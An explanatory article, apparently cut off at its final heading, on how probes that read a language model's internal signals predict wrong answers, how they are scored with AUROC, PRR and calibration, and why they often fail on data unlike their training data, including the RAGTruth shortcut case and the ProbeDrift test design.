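# Testing whether learned uncertainty probes work beyond their training distribution

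## What an uncertainty probe is and how it is scored

Large language models state wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so a reader often cannot tell them apart from the text alone. An uncertainty probe is a small classifier or regressor, separate from the language model, that uses signals from inside the model to predict whether its answer is wrong. If the prediction is reliable enough to use, the system can decline to answer, ask the user to clarify the question, or reason longer before answering. An early and widely used example comes from *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023), which presented evidence that a model's internal state indicates whether a statement is true, both for statements given to the model and for those it generates.

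Uncertainty probes are appealing largely because they add very little computation. They use signals that already exist once the model has answered, whereas methods that compare several answers to the same question must run the model several times. However, a probe must be trained on particular questions whose answers are known, and researchers disagree about how well it then works on other questions. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) cite recent papers on both sides in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. They trained over 2,000 probes and found strong scores on unseen questions from the training dataset, but mostly weak scores on questions further from it.

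### From questions to a trained probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for each token, called the hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta used throughout this literature, has 32 layers, and each hidden state consists of 4,096 numbers. A model also produces attention weights, which set how much each token draws on the tokens before it, and, after the last layer, a probability for every possible next token. A probe can take any of these signals as input.

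The researcher first runs the model on questions with reference answers and stores the chosen signals. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses greedy decoding, in which the model always emits its most probable next token, so each question yields one answer. Each answer then needs a correctness label. The label can come from a simple string comparison with the reference, a second language model acting as judge, or a scoring model such as AlignScore, which rates the factual consistency of two texts from 0 to 1. The choice of labeling method matters a good deal for long answers. An answer usually has several tokens, and each token has a hidden state at every layer, so the researcher also picks a layer and reduces its states to a single vector h, commonly by averaging over the answer's tokens or keeping only the last one.

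What remains is ordinary supervised learning. Let y = 1 stand for a wrong answer and y = 0 for a right one. The simplest probe is a logistic regression:

p(error) = sigmoid(w·h + b), with sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The vector w holds one weight for each entry of h, and b is a constant. The product w·h adds up the weighted entries, and the sigmoid squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe scores an answer by how far along that direction its hidden state lies. Training adjusts w and b to make the binary cross-entropy as small as possible on average over the training answers:

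loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

If the probe predicts a 0.9 probability that an answer is wrong, the loss is 0.11 when the answer is wrong and 2.30 when it is right (using natural logarithms), so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. A researcher who doubts that one direction is enough can replace w·h + b with a small neural network.

The training sets are small by the standards of machine learning. Stacey and colleagues fixed theirs at 1,800 answers. Srey and colleagues tested probes on one model, Qwen-3-8B, with different numbers of labelled answers. About 128 to 256 were enough for useful performance on questions from the same dataset, and adding more brought modest gains for the more informative signals. But a linear probe on Llama's hidden states has 4,097 adjustable numbers, more than twice the number of answers in a training set of 1,800, so in general many different directions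 w will fit every training label perfectly. These directions may give different predictions on other answers, and the training labels alone give no basis for choosing among them.

### The main families

SAPLMA, the probe that Azaria and Mitchell introduced, uses a multi-layer perceptron (a simple feedforward neural network) instead of a single direction. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025), the network has three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units and a sigmoid output, and is trained for five passes over the data with no tuning of the settings. On Llama-3.1-8B it has about 1.1 million weights. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on true and false statements rather than on answers to questions, and tried hidden states from five different layers of two 32-layer models. They trained on five topics at a time and tested on a held-out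 sixth, so they were already testing transfer to new topics. Later comparisons use the name SAPLMA for more or less any network of this shape applied to hidden states.

A related design predicts, before the model has written an answer, whether it knows the answer. Kadavath and colleagues introduced it in 2022 as P(IK), short for the probability that "I know". Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the full procedure in *SCIURus*. They ran the model 32 times on each question, with five solved examples in the prompt to fix the format, and counted an output as correct if it contained any accepted answer. They stored the last layer's vector at the last token of the question and fitted a logistic classifier to the share of correct outputs, using between 2,048 and 8,192 questions per task and holding back a fifth of them for testing. If the model answers a question correctly in 47% of runs,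 the classifier should return 0.47, which is an error probability of 0.53. Cross-entropy works with fractional labels because the loss is smallest when the predicted probability equals the label. This type of probe uses only the question, so it can estimate how often the model would answer that question incorrectly, but it cannot distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question.

Other probes use the model's attention. Lookback Lens, from Chuang and colleagues (2024), compares the model's attention to the supplied context with its attention to its own newly generated text, and fits a linear classifier to those ratios. This suits summarisation and similar tasks, where an answer that makes little use of the source text is suspect. Uncertainty heads, from Shelmanov and colleagues (2025), use a small transformer, the same type of network as the language model, which takes attention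 maps and token probabilities as input. Shelmanov and colleagues designed it to check individual claims within a longer text. Stacey and colleagues adapted it to score whole answers so that they could compare it directly with the other probes.

Density-based probes start from the thought that an answer may be doubtful when its hidden states lie far from those of known answers. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, compute, for each layer, the centre μ and the covariance matrix Σ of token vectors from selected training answers. They then measure how far each new token vector h lies from that centre by the Mahalanobis distance, here in its squared form:

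MD(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

The distance gives more weight to differences in directions where the training vectors vary little. SATMD averages this distance over the answer's tokens at each layer, then combines the layers using weights from a regression on the correctness labels. Its variant SATRMD measures the distance relative to a second, background collection of text, so a token that would be unusual in any text counts less. The regression makes both methods supervised probes, so they too have a training distribution.

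Maximum sequence probability (MSP) has none. It is the probability that the model gave its own answer, the product of the probabilities of the successive tokens:

p(answer | question) = p(token 1 | question) × p(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

If the three tokens of an answer had probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the MSP is their product, 0.36, and a lower value means more uncertainty. MSP is not fitted to correctness labels, so a change of training data cannot affect it. This makes it the obvious baseline for a probe that is meant to work beyond its training distribution. Teplica and colleagues object that token probabilities confuse uncertainty about content with uncertainty about wording. The survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is sure of an amount but divides its probability between "10 cents" and "$0.10".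 MSP also shrinks with every added token, so a long answer can look uncertain just because it is long.

Liang and colleagues point out that the hidden state contains at least as much information as the token probabilities, because the model computes the probabilities from it by a fixed map. This comparison applies before any averaging over tokens, and the probe still has to learn from a limited number of labelled answers how to use that information. What it learns is not guaranteed to hold for other questions, so a probe on hidden states may not beat MSP everywhere.

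### Ranking scores and calibration

People use a probe's output in two ways, and each is scored with separate measures. One use is to rank answers from most to least doubtful, which is enough for someone who has time to check only a tenth of them by hand. The other is to estimate each answer's risk of error, and these estimates must be accurate if someone wants to block every answer with a risk above 30%.

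AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a probe's uncertainty scores rank wrong answers above right ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1 and a random one 0.5. This definition requires every answer to be either right or wrong, so it doesn't directly apply when the label is a graded score such as AlignScore's.

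The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) also depends only on order, but it accepts graded labels. Suppose a user discards answers one at a time, the most uncertain first, and after each step records the average correctness of those that remain. Plotting that average against the share of discarded answers gives a curve, and a good uncertainty score makes it rise quickly. PRR compares the area under this curve (AUC) with two reference points:

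PRR = (AUC_probe − AUC_random) / (AUC_oracle − AUC_random)

The random baseline discards answers in random order, and the oracle discards the worst ones first. A PRR of 1 means the probe matches the oracle, and 0 means it does no better than chance. The PRR is negative when the probe tends to discard good answers first.

A case with four answers shows both measures at work. Answers A and B are right, C and D are wrong, and the probe ranks them C, B, D, A from most to least uncertain. There are four pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The probe puts the wrong answer higher in three of them (C over A, C over B, D over A) and fails on the pair of D and B, so the AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75. For PRR, one discards answers in the probe's order and compares the result with the oracle, which removes C and D first:

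| Answers rejected | Left by the probe | Average correctness | Left by the oracle | Average correctness | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C, D | 0.500 | A, B, C, D | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | A, B, D | 0.667 | A, B, D | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| 2 | A, D | 0.500 | A, B | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 3 | A | 1.000 | A | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Mean | | 0.667 | | 0.792 | 0.500 |

With so few points, we can use the mean of each column in place of the area under the curve. The PRR is then (0.667 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5), or about 0.57.

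AUROC and PRR usually move together, but they are not interchangeable. In the order C, A, B, D, the most confident answer is wrong, and in the order B, C, D, A, the most doubtful answer is right. Both orders have an AUROC of 0.5, but their PRRs are about −0.29 and +0.29 respectively. The PRRs differ because PRR averages over smaller and smaller sets of remaining answers, so the last few answers weigh heavily and a confident error lowers the score sharply. The two scales also differ, since a score of 0.5 is respectable for PRR but no better than chance for AUROC.

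Halving every probability that the probe returns changes neither measure, since the order stays the same. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities of error and observed error rates. It is usually summarized by the expected calibration error (ECE), where 0 is perfect. To compute ECE, one sorts the answers into bins by predicted probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the actual share of wrong answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Srey and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, as is common.

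Suppose the probe gives the four answers above error probabilities of 0.9 for C, 0.7 for B, 0.6 for D and 0.2 for A, and we split them into two bins at 0.5. In the upper bin, the average prediction is 0.73 and two of the three answers are wrong, a gap of 0.07. In the lower bin, the prediction is 0.2 and the single answer is right, a gap of 0.2. Weighting the gaps by three quarters and one quarter gives an ECE of 0.10. If we halve all four probabilities, every answer falls into the lower bin, where the average prediction is 0.30 and the error rate is 0.50. The ECE doubles to 0.20, but AUROC and PRR don't change.

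A probe can also be well calibrated but useless for ranking. Liang and colleagues observe that a constant score equal to the overall accuracy has zero calibration error and no value for ranking. A probe that returned 0.5 for all four answers would be perfectly calibrated but would not help choose among them. A claim that a probe "works" on new data is therefore incomplete unless the measure is known, and that measure is usually a ranking score. Of the 146 papers in their survey that evaluate uncertainty estimates against correctness, 81 report only ranking measures.

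### What changes when the data change

A probe learns from pairs of a hidden state h and a label y, sampled from a joint distribution. This distribution factors into P(h) × P(y|h), where P(h) is how often each type of hidden state occurs and P(y|h) is how likely an error is given that state. The probe is trained to approximate P(y|h). Several parts of this setup can change on new data, with different consequences.

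A shift in the inputs changes P(h), the distribution of hidden states. Suppose a quiz service trains a probe when a tenth of its questions are about sport, and a year later half of them are. The model's error rate on each type of question is the same as before, so P(y|h) is unchanged and an ideal probe would need no revision. But a real probe's training data included few hidden states from sport questions. Many directions fit that data, and training may have produced one that does badly on sport.

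The error rate P(y) can also change. Stacey and colleagues used GPT-5 to grade answers, and it marked 7% wrong on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 37.5% wrong on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge set. If the two sets differed only in this rate, the hidden states of wrong answers would have the same distribution in both, and so would those of right answers. By Bayes' rule, the odds of error for every hidden state would then be higher on TriviaQA by the same factor, (0.375/0.625) / (0.07/0.93), which is about 8. An answer with a 20% risk of error on SciQ would have a risk of about 67% on TriviaQA. The ranking of answers by risk would not change, so the AUROC of a probe trained on SciQ would stay the same, apart from sampling noise, but its stated probabilities would be badly wrong.

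The most damaging change is in P(y|h), the relation between hidden state and error, where the same hidden state comes to indicate a different chance of error. PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, provides a plausible example. Stacey and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes answered these questions with a bare yes or no, and that AlignScore rated those answers low. A probe trained on such data could learn to associate the hidden states of bare yes-or-no answers with error. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, a bare yes may be correct. The probe would then assign high uncertainty to correct answers, and its ranking and calibration would both fail.

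These labels overlap. The overall error rate, P(y), is the average of P(y|h) over all the hidden states that occur, so it can change only if P(h) or P(y|h) changes. If sport questions are harder than the rest, the quiz service's shift in topics also raises its error rate. In the arithmetic for SciQ and TriviaQA, the change in the error rate altered P(y|h) for every hidden state, but in a uniform way that preserved their order.

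It is hard to establish which of these changes makes probes fail. Stacey and colleagues used partial least squares, a regression that compresses the hidden states into a few directions chosen to predict correctness. On TriviaQA, the rank correlation between its predictions and the correctness scores was 0.54 when they fitted it on TriviaQA's own training questions, and 0.27 when they fitted it on summarisation data. Linear probes could still do well when trained and tested on each dataset separately. They infer that the hidden states still contain information about correctness, but that the way they encode it appears to change from one dataset to another. This is reasonable, but their result does not rule out the milder alternative. There may be a direction that works for both datasets, which the training data from one of them was not enough to identify. In that case, a shift in the inputs,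 together with too few labelled answers, would account for much of the loss.

Changing the dataset rarely isolates one cause. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that in their graded series of tests, the test sets differ in diversity, answer length depends on the task and the dataset, and a new task usually brings a new domain and a new level of difficulty. Their SciQ answers average 1.5 words, while their summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles average 54. Moving a probe from one dataset to the other exposes it to unfamiliar hidden states, a different error rate, and very likely a different relation between the two.

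## How a probe scores well on familiar data for the wrong reason

Researchers usually test a probe by shuffling a single dataset of answers, training the probe on most of them and scoring it on the rest. This is an in-distribution (ID) test, because the test answers are new to the probe but come from the same source as the training answers. It detects a probe that has only memorized its training set. But because the split is random, features that accompany errors in the training answers also accompany them in the test answers. If the language model makes most of its mistakes on chemistry questions, a probe can score well on both parts by detecting chemistry. A feature that accompanies errors in the training data but not in general is called a shortcut. A high ID score doesn't show whether a probe relies on a shortcut or on a genuine sign of error.

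Some recent papers still report only in-distribution (ID) tests. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports AUROCs between 0.904 and 1.000 for linear probes trained on three models and four datasets of 400 items each. Each probe was tested only on held-out items from its own training dataset, and Aiersilan calls transfer to other datasets an important next step. One dataset consists of 400 true and false statements built from 78 facts, such as the capital of France, so each fact appears about five times on average. The split balances true and false statements, but its description doesn't mention keeping all the statements about one fact on the same side. Many test statements therefore probably concern facts that also appear in the labeled training data, so an AUROC of 1.00 on them is weak evidence that the probe works on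 new facts.

### The arithmetic of a pooled score

Shortcuts do most damage when a dataset mixes tasks of unequal difficulty. Suppose a language model answers 100 questions in each of two tasks, and gets 80 wrong in task A and 20 wrong in task B. A probe gives every answer in task A the same high uncertainty score and every answer in task B the same low one. It has learned to recognize the task and nothing else. Over both tasks there are 100 wrong and 100 right answers, which make 10,000 pairs:

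| Wrong answer from | Right answer from | Pairs | Ranked correctly (ties count half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1,600 | 800 |
| A | B | 6,400 | 6,400 |
| B | A | 400 | 0 |
| B | B | 1,600 | 800 |
| Total | | 10,000 | 8,000 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.80, which many papers would report as a good result. Within task A or task B alone, every answer gets the same score, so the AUROC is 0.50. On a new task C, the probe gives every answer the same score, or scores that vary for reasons unrelated to error, and the AUROC is again 0.50. Testing on a held-out split of the A and B mixture would not reveal this problem, because the split has the same two tasks and error rates.

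A probe that detects errors within a task can score lower than the task detector. Suppose a second probe ignores the task and ranks a wrong answer above a right one 70% of the time, whichever tasks the two answers come from. Its pooled AUROC is 0.70, below the task detector's 0.80, although only the second probe helps anyone choose among answers to the same task. Combining the two signals raises the pooled AUROC modestly, because only 3,200 of the 10,000 pairs compare answers within a task. If comparisons between tasks still depend only on the task, raising the AUROC within each task from 0.50 to 0.70 increases the pooled AUROC from 0.80 to 0.86.

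Training can also favor a probe that only distinguishes between tasks. Suppose the error rate is 0.8 in task A and 0.2 in task B, and a probe predicts those rates for every example in each task. Its average cross-entropy is 0.50, compared with 0.69 for a probe that always predicts 0.5, and it is perfectly calibrated on the mixture. Gradient descent can therefore settle on this solution, and an ID test would not reveal the problem.

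The shortcut does carry true information about this particular mixture. If a product will only ever handle these two tasks in equal numbers, someone with time to check half the answers should check those from task A. But whoever runs the product normally knows which task a prompt belongs to and doesn't need a probe to find out.

### The case of RAGTruth

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found this pattern in RAGTruth, a widely used benchmark. It contains 17,790 responses by six language models to 2,965 prompts, each of which supplies source material. Human annotators marked the hallucinations. The three tasks are answering everyday questions from retrieved text, summarising news, and data-to-text writing, where the model describes a business from structured data in JSON format.

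The detector they examined most closely was ReDeEP, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2025 and which had the best published results on RAGTruth. It combines two measurements from inside the model. The first is how much the model's copying heads, which carry text over from the prompt, attend to the source. The second is how strongly the model's feedforward layers alter the representation, which Sun and colleagues treat as a sign that the model is adding its own knowledge. Low attention to the source and large alterations raise the hallucination score. When they evaluated ReDeEP on the three tasks together, the version that scores single tokens had an AUROC of 0.733 for Llama-2 7B.

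Dubanowska and colleagues separated the tasks and found large differences, both in how often Llama-2 7B hallucinates and in how well ReDeEP detects it:

| Task | Responses with hallucinations | ReDeEP's AUROC within the task |
|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text | 86% | 0.40 |
| Question answering | 52% | 0.64 |
| Summarisation | 46% | 0.58 |

ReDeEP's AUROC on each of the three tasks is well below its pooled 0.733, and on data-to-text it ranks answers worse than chance. A rule that flags every data-to-text response as a hallucination and passes everything else had a pooled AUROC of 0.712, although it uses nothing from inside the model and gives all data-to-text responses the same score. The rule's correlation with the true labels was 0.45, compared with 0.40 for ReDeEP. On Llama-2 13B, where 95% of data-to-text responses contain hallucinations, the rule had an AUROC of 0.809 and ReDeEP had 0.818.

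Counting pairs as we did for tasks A and B shows where ReDeEP's pooled score of 0.733 comes from. The published precision and recall figures for Llama-2 7B imply a test set of 150 responses per task, with hallucinations in 123 data-to-text responses, 52 answers and 51 summaries. In about 73% of all pairs of a hallucinated and a clean response, the two responses come from different tasks. The prompt-format rule is right on 79% of those pairs, and ReDeEP on about 80%, a figure inferred from its pooled score. On pairs from the same task, the rule can only score 50%, and ReDeEP averages 55%. Nearly all of ReDeEP's apparent skill therefore comes from comparisons between tasks, where the prompt-format rule does about as well.

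A supervised probe could easily learn the same shortcut. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the last layer's hidden state at the last token to predict whether a prompt belonged to the JSON task, and it made no ranking errors on the test set (AUROC 1.0). This proves that the format can be read from the hidden states, but not that any given detector relies on it. The evidence that a detector does is the gap between its score on pooled data and its scores on separate tasks. Their logistic regression for hallucinations also had that gap, with an AUROC of 0.795 on the pooled data and between 0.64 and 0.69 on the single tasks. It still beat chance within every task, and it matched or outperformed ReDeEP on all of them.

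The logistic regression trained on RAGTruth scored 0.795 on that dataset but only 0.514 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. When trained on SQuAD, it reached 0.686 there, so the hidden states on SQuAD contain a usable signal that training on RAGTruth failed to capture. A probe trained on SQuAD scored 0.448 on RAGTruth. Tuning alone can cause a similar failure. ReDeEP needs only a few settings chosen per dataset, yet these settings also transferred poorly to Dolly, another dataset with supplied source text. On Llama-3 8B, its AUROC on Dolly was 0.622 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.501 with settings tuned on RAGTruth.

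The size of the drop to 0.514 is uncertain for two reasons. First, the labels changed along with the questions, since human annotators judged the RAGTruth responses and Llama-3 70B judged the SQuAD answers against references. Second, the logistic regression's AUROC appears to have been computed from yes-or-no decisions rather than graded scores, because the published values mostly equal the average recall over the two classes. With that method, a probe that puts nearly every SQuAD answer on the same side of its threshold would score about 0.5 even if it ranked the answers well. SAPLMA's figures don't follow this pattern, and its AUROC still fell from 0.749 to 0.552. So the ranking does get much worse on SQuAD, but the linear probe may have lost less of it than the published numbers suggest.

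Dubanowska and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they conclude that every method they tried does no better than random outside its training distribution. Logistic regressions trained on one RAGTruth task and tested on another had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56, but a SAPLMA probe trained on summaries reached 0.65 on data-to-text responses. The researchers acknowledge that some method might transfer between particular datasets, or for a narrower definition of hallucination.

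Their guidelines for later work follow from these findings. Researchers should first define what they mean by a hallucination, preferably restricting it to one specific type. They should then compare a new detector with naive rules based on features of the training set, and with simple linear probes. They should train or tune on one dataset and evaluate on another, even when the method has only a few adjustable settings. A detector presented as tracking truth should also be logically consistent, for instance by reversing its verdict when someone negates a statement, and it should ideally point to the faulty part of an answer. Researchers should also report scores for each task, as RAGTruth did.

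The naive rule and the separate scores take almost no work, and either would have exposed the problem with RAGTruth. But both work only for shortcuts that the researcher has thought of. If error rates within a single task differ between easy and hard topics, short and long answers, or common and obscure names, a probe can still achieve a respectable AUROC on that task by recognizing the group. Testing on another dataset can expose shortcuts that nobody has thought of, provided that the new dataset doesn't share them.

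### Many probes with the same ID score

A probe can also fail on new data even when training did not favor a shortcut, because many probes fit the same training labels. Consider a hidden state with only two entries, h₁ and h₂, where h₁ is a genuine sign of error and h₂ marks a certain prompt format. Suppose the two entries are equal in every answer from the training source. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) then give identical predictions on both training and held-out answers from that source, so ID testing cannot distinguish the two probes. On a dataset where the format never occurs, h₂ is always 0, so the first probe still works but the second gives every answer the same score.

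With real hidden states, the vectors of 1,800 training answers span at most 1,800 of the 4,096 dimensions, so a linear probe can have any weights in the remaining dimensions, of which there are at least 2,296, without changing a single training prediction. Plain gradient descent leaves these weights at their random starting values, because each step only adds a combination of the training vectors to w. Held-out answers from the same dataset mostly resemble the training answers, so the random weights should have little effect on the ID score. But answers from another dataset may extend into the remaining dimensions, and the random weights then affect how the probe ranks them.

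This problem is called underspecification, and *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a problem for machine learning in general. If it affects probes, those trained with different random choices should have similar scores on in-distribution (ID) data but more varied scores on other data, which we can check by repeating the training.

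Stacey and colleagues ran such a check for SAPLMA on Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each probe with five random seeds, the numbers that initialize a program's random choices, and tested it on SciQ. The training answers came from SciQ itself, from nine other datasets with SciQ left out, or from three summarisation datasets. The last two are out-of-distribution (OOD) tests, since the test data differ from the training data. The table gives the mean PRR over the five seeds, followed by the standard deviation:

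| Hidden states | Trained on SciQ | Trained on nine other datasets | Trained on summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | 0.62 ± 0.03 | 0.51 ± 0.07 | 0.29 ± 0.10 |
| Last layer | 0.57 ± 0.03 | 0.08 ± 0.12 | −0.02 ± 0.18 |

The ID scores barely depend on the seed. After training on summarisation, the spread across seeds is more than three times as large for the middle layer and six times as large for the last layer. A single run can therefore be very misleading. With the one seed that Stacey and colleagues used for their main results, the last-layer probe had a PRR of −0.33, which looks as if it had learned the relation backwards, but the average over five seeds is −0.02, which indicates almost no relation.

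Underspecification predicts this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that underspecification is the cause. Stacey and colleagues don't state what the seed varies. It might set only the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples, in which case the scatter arises because the data allow more than one solution. It might also select which 1,800 answers go into the training set, and then part of the scatter reflects differences in the data. Some increase in scatter is also unavoidable as a ranking approaches chance. SciQ's test set has 1,000 answers, about 70 of them wrong. Ordering them at random gives an AUROC with a standard deviation of about 0.04, or roughly 0.07 on a scale like PRR's, where chance is 0 instead of 0.5. The last layer's 0.18 is well above 0.07, but the middle layer's 0.10 is not far from it.

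Averaging over several test sets makes the estimates steadier. Over SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA, the standard deviation for the middle-layer probe was 0.01 when trained on each test set's own training data and 0.05 when trained on summarisation. Even so, the main seed's average after summarisation training was 0.30, against 0.22 over five seeds, so the main results may somewhat overstate this probe's performance. A second run could easily reverse the order of two probes that differ by 0.1 in PRR on a single OOD dataset with one seed each.

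Stacey and colleagues tested whether more training data of the same type would fix the problem. With four times as many answers, the middle-layer probe's average ID score rose from 0.59 to 0.62. After training on summarisation, its score was 0.30 with the original amount of data, 0.17 with twice as much and 0.32 with four times as much. The largest training set had 7,200 answers, more than the number of entries in a hidden state, so a shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation. Additional summaries repeat the coincidences in the first 1,800. In the example with two entries, a million more answers with h₁ = h₂ would not distinguish the two probes.

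### What learning theory can guarantee

One might hope to skip the OOD test and calculate a limit on how much worse a probe can get. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound of this kind. It concerns classifiers that make yes-or-no decisions. Here "error" means the share of answers that the probe judges incorrectly, the source is the distribution it trained on, and the target is the new one. Leaving aside a term for the uncertainty of finite samples, the bound for every probe g in a given class, such as all linear probes, is:

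target error(g) ≤ source error(g) + ½ d(source, target) + λ

The divergence d measures how differently pairs of probes can behave on the two distributions. Any two probes in the class disagree on some share of source answers and some share of target answers, and d is twice the largest difference between these shares across all pairs. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single probe in the class can achieve. It is small if one probe works well on both distributions, and large if the relation between hidden states and errors has changed so much that none does.

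To prove the bound, let g* be the probe that achieves λ. On the target, g can be wrong only where g* is wrong or where the two disagree, so the target error of g is at most that of g* plus their disagreement rate there. By the definition of d, that rate exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most ½ d. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. The source and target errors of g* sum to λ, so combining these inequalities gives the bound.

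An ID test estimates the source error but gives no information about the divergence d or about λ. The divergence is large when two probes agree on nearly all source answers but disagree on many target answers, so it is closely related to underspecification. Ben-David and colleagues show that a divergence of this type can be estimated without labels by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The more accurate the classifier, the larger the divergence.

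For probes on hidden states, that classifier tends to separate source from target perfectly, which makes the bound uninformative. Suppose someone trains a hallucination probe on RAGTruth's other two tasks and wants a guarantee for data-to-text, whose JSON prompts the logistic regression recognized without error. The JSON classifier and a trivial probe that always answers "no" agree on every source answer and disagree on every target answer, so ½ d equals 1, its maximum. The bound then limits the target error to 1 plus the other terms, but an error rate can never exceed 1 anyway. The finite-sample term is even larger. For linear probes on hidden states with 4,096 entries and 1,800 unlabelled answers from each distribution, it is about 24 at 95% confidence, and bringing it below 1 would require roughly two million answers from each.

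A useless bound doesn't mean that the probe will fail. The divergence depends on the worst pair of probes in the class, and a hallucination probe that gives no weight to the JSON format may transfer well even though ½ d is 1. The bound also covers only yes-or-no decisions, so it includes errors from a badly placed threshold and doesn't directly limit AUROC or PRR. Finally, λ depends on the probes' errors on the target, so estimating it requires labelled target answers, which could be used to test the probe directly.

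## How to build test sets that differ from the training data

No formula guarantees how a probe will perform on new data, so researchers must collect labelled answers from a different source and test the probe on them. The source can be a different topic, dataset, or task, or the same questions reworded. Stacey and colleagues surveyed 16 papers on probes published since 2024. Three contained no out-of-distribution (OOD) test, and no two of the other 13 used the same combination of OOD datasets. When one paper reports a higher score than another, readers therefore cannot tell whether its probe is better or its test is easier.

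The survey distinguishes three types of shift. A researcher can train on a mixture of datasets and test on one left out of it, train on one dataset and test on another with the same task, or train only on tasks that differ from the test task. Stacey and colleagues report that 54% of the papers tested a single type, but their paper-by-paper listing shows six of the 13 papers (46%) testing one type and seven testing two. No paper tested all three. Seven papers reported that their method beat every baseline under shift, but none of them compared it with both a strong untrained baseline, such as maximum sequence probability (MSP), and a simple probe on middle-layer hidden states.

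### The ProbeDrift design

Stacey and colleagues built ProbeDrift, a fixed collection of training and test splits released as a Python library, to put probes through the same tests. Of its six evaluation datasets, four contain questions (SciQ, TriviaQA, PubMedQA and CoQA) and two contain news articles to summarise (XSum and CNN/Daily Mail). CoQA's questions are conversational and refer to a supplied passage. Answers average about two words on SciQ, TriviaQA and CoQA, and between 21 and 54 words on the other three. SciQ has 1,000 test answers, and the other datasets have 2,000 each.

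For every evaluation dataset, the researcher trains the probe five times, each time on 1,800 answers from a different source. For TriviaQA, the five training sets are:

| Condition | Training answers |
|---|---|
| Same dataset | 1,800 from TriviaQA |
| Leave-one-dataset-out | 200 each from SciQ, CoQA, PubMedQA, MMLU, TruthfulQA, MedQUAD, XSum, CNN/Daily Mail and SamSum |
| One dataset, same task | 1,800 from MedQUAD |
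| Several datasets, different task | 600 each from XSum, CNN/Daily Mail and SamSum |
| One dataset, different task | 1,800 from SamSum |

Four of these datasets are used only for training: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), MedQUAD (medical questions with long answers), and SamSum (chat conversations with summaries). When the evaluation dataset is XSum or CNN/Daily Mail, SamSum becomes the same-task source, MedQUAD becomes the single source from a different task, and the different-task mixture consists of 300 answers from each of six question-answering datasets.

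All five conditions use the same TriviaQA test answers, and only the training data change. This is an advantage over the more common design, which tests one trained probe on several datasets, because errors are easier to predict on some datasets than on others. When Stacey and colleagues trained SAPLMA on each dataset's own middle-layer hidden states, its prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) was 0.74 on TriviaQA but only 0.24 on CNN/Daily Mail. A probe trained on TriviaQA should therefore score lower on CNN/Daily Mail even if the shift did no damage. With fixed test answers, a lower score must come from the training data, although the cause could be any property of those data, such as how reliable their correctness labels are. MSP has the same score in every condition, so it serves as a reference level.

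The fixed total of 1,800 has a similar purpose. If the leave-one-dataset-out mixture contained 1,800 answers from each of its nine datasets, the probe would train on 16,200, and a good score could reflect either the variety of the data or the amount. But with a fixed total, a more varied training set has fewer answers from each source. For example, the mixture for TriviaQA contains only 200 answers from SciQ, which may be too few to learn what errors on science questions look like. A low score in this condition could therefore mean either that variety doesn't help or that 200 answers per dataset are too few to benefit from it.

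### Leaving one dataset out

Six of the 13 papers in the survey used leave-one-dataset-out tests, and Azaria and Mitchell's held-out topics were an early version of the same idea. The test imitates a realistic situation in which a developer trains a probe on all the available labelled data and users then ask a new type of question. It also uses data efficiently, since each dataset serves once as the test set while a probe is trained on the others.

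Its weakness is that a dataset presented as new can still overlap with the training data. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment on LLaMA 30b, a larger model, and added a seventh topic of 10,000 statements about capitals. Probes trained on the other six topics classified about 97% of these statements correctly, compared with about 73% when animals were the held-out topic. Levinstein and Herrmann note that the statements about capitals overlap substantially with those about cities, which were in the training data. This overlap accounts for part of the 97% accuracy.

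ProbeDrift's mixtures contain datasets similar to the test set, though no such obvious duplicates. When TriviaQA is held out, 1,200 of the 1,800 training answers come from other question-answering datasets, and those from SciQ and CoQA are as short as TriviaQA's own. Doing well on this test shows that a probe can handle an unfamiliar dataset of a familiar type. To find out how much the probe depends on the similar datasets, one could also replace SciQ and CoQA with answers from the remaining datasets and measure the change in performance.

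### The reduced version

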